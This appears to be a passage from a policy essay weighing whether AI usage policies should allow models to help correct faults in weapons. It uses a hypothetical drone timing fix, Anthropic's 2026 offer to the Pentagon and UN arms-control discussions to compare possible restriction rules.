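Assaad and Dorsey start from a framework by a research group at the engineering body IEEE, which has nine lifecycle stages and five activities that recur throughout. One of these activities combines testing, monitoring, software updates and maintenance, so the framework treats updates as recurring work. Assaad and Dorsey reduce the nine stages to planning, design, development and deployment, and put maintenance under deployment. They conclude that one legal review before deployment is no longer enough for a model that can change afterwards. Their proposal shows that a drafter can keep the names of the stages and still require repeated checks, as long as the checks aren't tied to one stage.

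### Fixes that make a weapon safer

None of the six designs deals comfortably with the timing fix, because it makes the drone safer for bystanders and also better at destroying trucks. Suppose that in 100 attacks on moving trucks the old software hits 60 times and strikes the road 40 times, and that one miss in 20 injures a bystander. The corrected software hits 90 times and misses ten times:

Old software: 40 misses × 1/20 = 2 bystanders injured

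Corrected software: 10 misses × 1/20 = 0.5 bystanders injured

The case for allowing the fix is that the army already has the drone and will fly it either way. If an AI company refuses to help, the drones stay in service with the fault, and the people most likely to suffer are those who happen to be on the road. With the fix, the army would also need fewer attacks, because it could destroy 60 trucks with about 67 drones instead of 100.

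The argument against this is that armies use a weapon more when it works better. If the army flew four times as many attacks after the fix, it would again injure two bystanders, and would destroy 360 trucks instead of 60. Commanders might also lift a rule against attacking near houses, where a miss is more dangerous. The figures also leave out the soldiers in the trucks, who matter to a company that doesn't want its model to take part in killing at all.

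The case for the fix is stronger when an army already uses the weapon heavily, at least for a company whose main concern is civilians. In this example, attacks would have to quadruple before bystanders were worse off. The case is much weaker when the fault keeps the weapon out of use. If commanders had grounded the drone because of its misses, the fix would return it to service, and the fair comparison would be between 0.5 injuries and none.

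Anthropic's offer to the Pentagon in February 2026 resembles the grounded drone. In the statement refusing to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work directly with the Pentagon on research and development "to improve the reliability of these systems", and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted. If the research had succeeded, it would have removed the unreliability that Anthropic gave as a reason for refusing. Amodei was open about this, and wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence.

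"These systems" could mean AI models like Claude or the weapons themselves. Research on how often a model misreads a picture would help hospitals as well as armies. Research on how reliably a drone selects and attacks a target is weapons development by any sensible definition, and both the ban on weapon functions and the ban based on intent would cover it. Anthropic's public usage policy at the time banned customers from designing or modifying weapons, so the company was offering to do something close to this for one government, under its own supervision.

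That difference can reasonably be defended, because a company that takes part in the research can see the test results and object to them, but it sees almost none of this when a stranger asks for a coding fix. In making the offer, though, Amodei didn't specify how much reliability would be enough or who would decide. He also gave a second reason for caution, which is that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. A more accurate model doesn't supply those.

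The safety argument for a single fix can also be applied to a whole class of weapons. At a preparatory meeting for the November conference, Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm, and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate offered no test results or information about how armies use these weapons, both of which are needed to judge whether a given weapon reduces harm.

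A restriction could allow some safety fixes without allowing all of them. For example, it could allow repairs that bring a weapon up to the performance its reviewers have already approved. The timing fix would qualify if they approved the drone on the assumption that it hits moving trucks. An AI company would need the approval documents to apply this rule. A manufacturer could also abuse it by promising near-perfect accuracy at the start, so that every later improvement counted as a repair.

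Another rule would allow only changes that stop or prevent attacks, such as an abort command or a check that blocks any strike on an ambulance. The GGE on LAWS draft listed timely deactivation and self-destruct mechanisms among its measures for human control. A company can often recognise such a change from the code, because the change adds a condition the drone must meet before attacking. The rule would exclude the timing fix. It also carries a risk, because a model that can recognise ambulances to avoid them can also find them if somebody reverses the condition.

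A third possibility is to let crews install the corrected timing software at once but keep the existing limits on the drone's use. Commanders would still have to keep the drone away from houses until a legal reviewer had studied the new test results. This directly addresses the worry that a better weapon will be used more. An AI company can't check from outside whether commanders obey, so the rule belongs in a ministry's orders or in a contract that gives someone independent the right to inspect.

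A usage policy could also let a model explain a dangerous fault without writing the correction. At Dhahran, a clear warning could have told the crew to restart the Patriot every few hours, which would have reset its clock without new software. The model could likewise tell the drone's crew that the drone's shots land behind moving trucks and that they should attack only parked ones until somebody corrects the timestamps.
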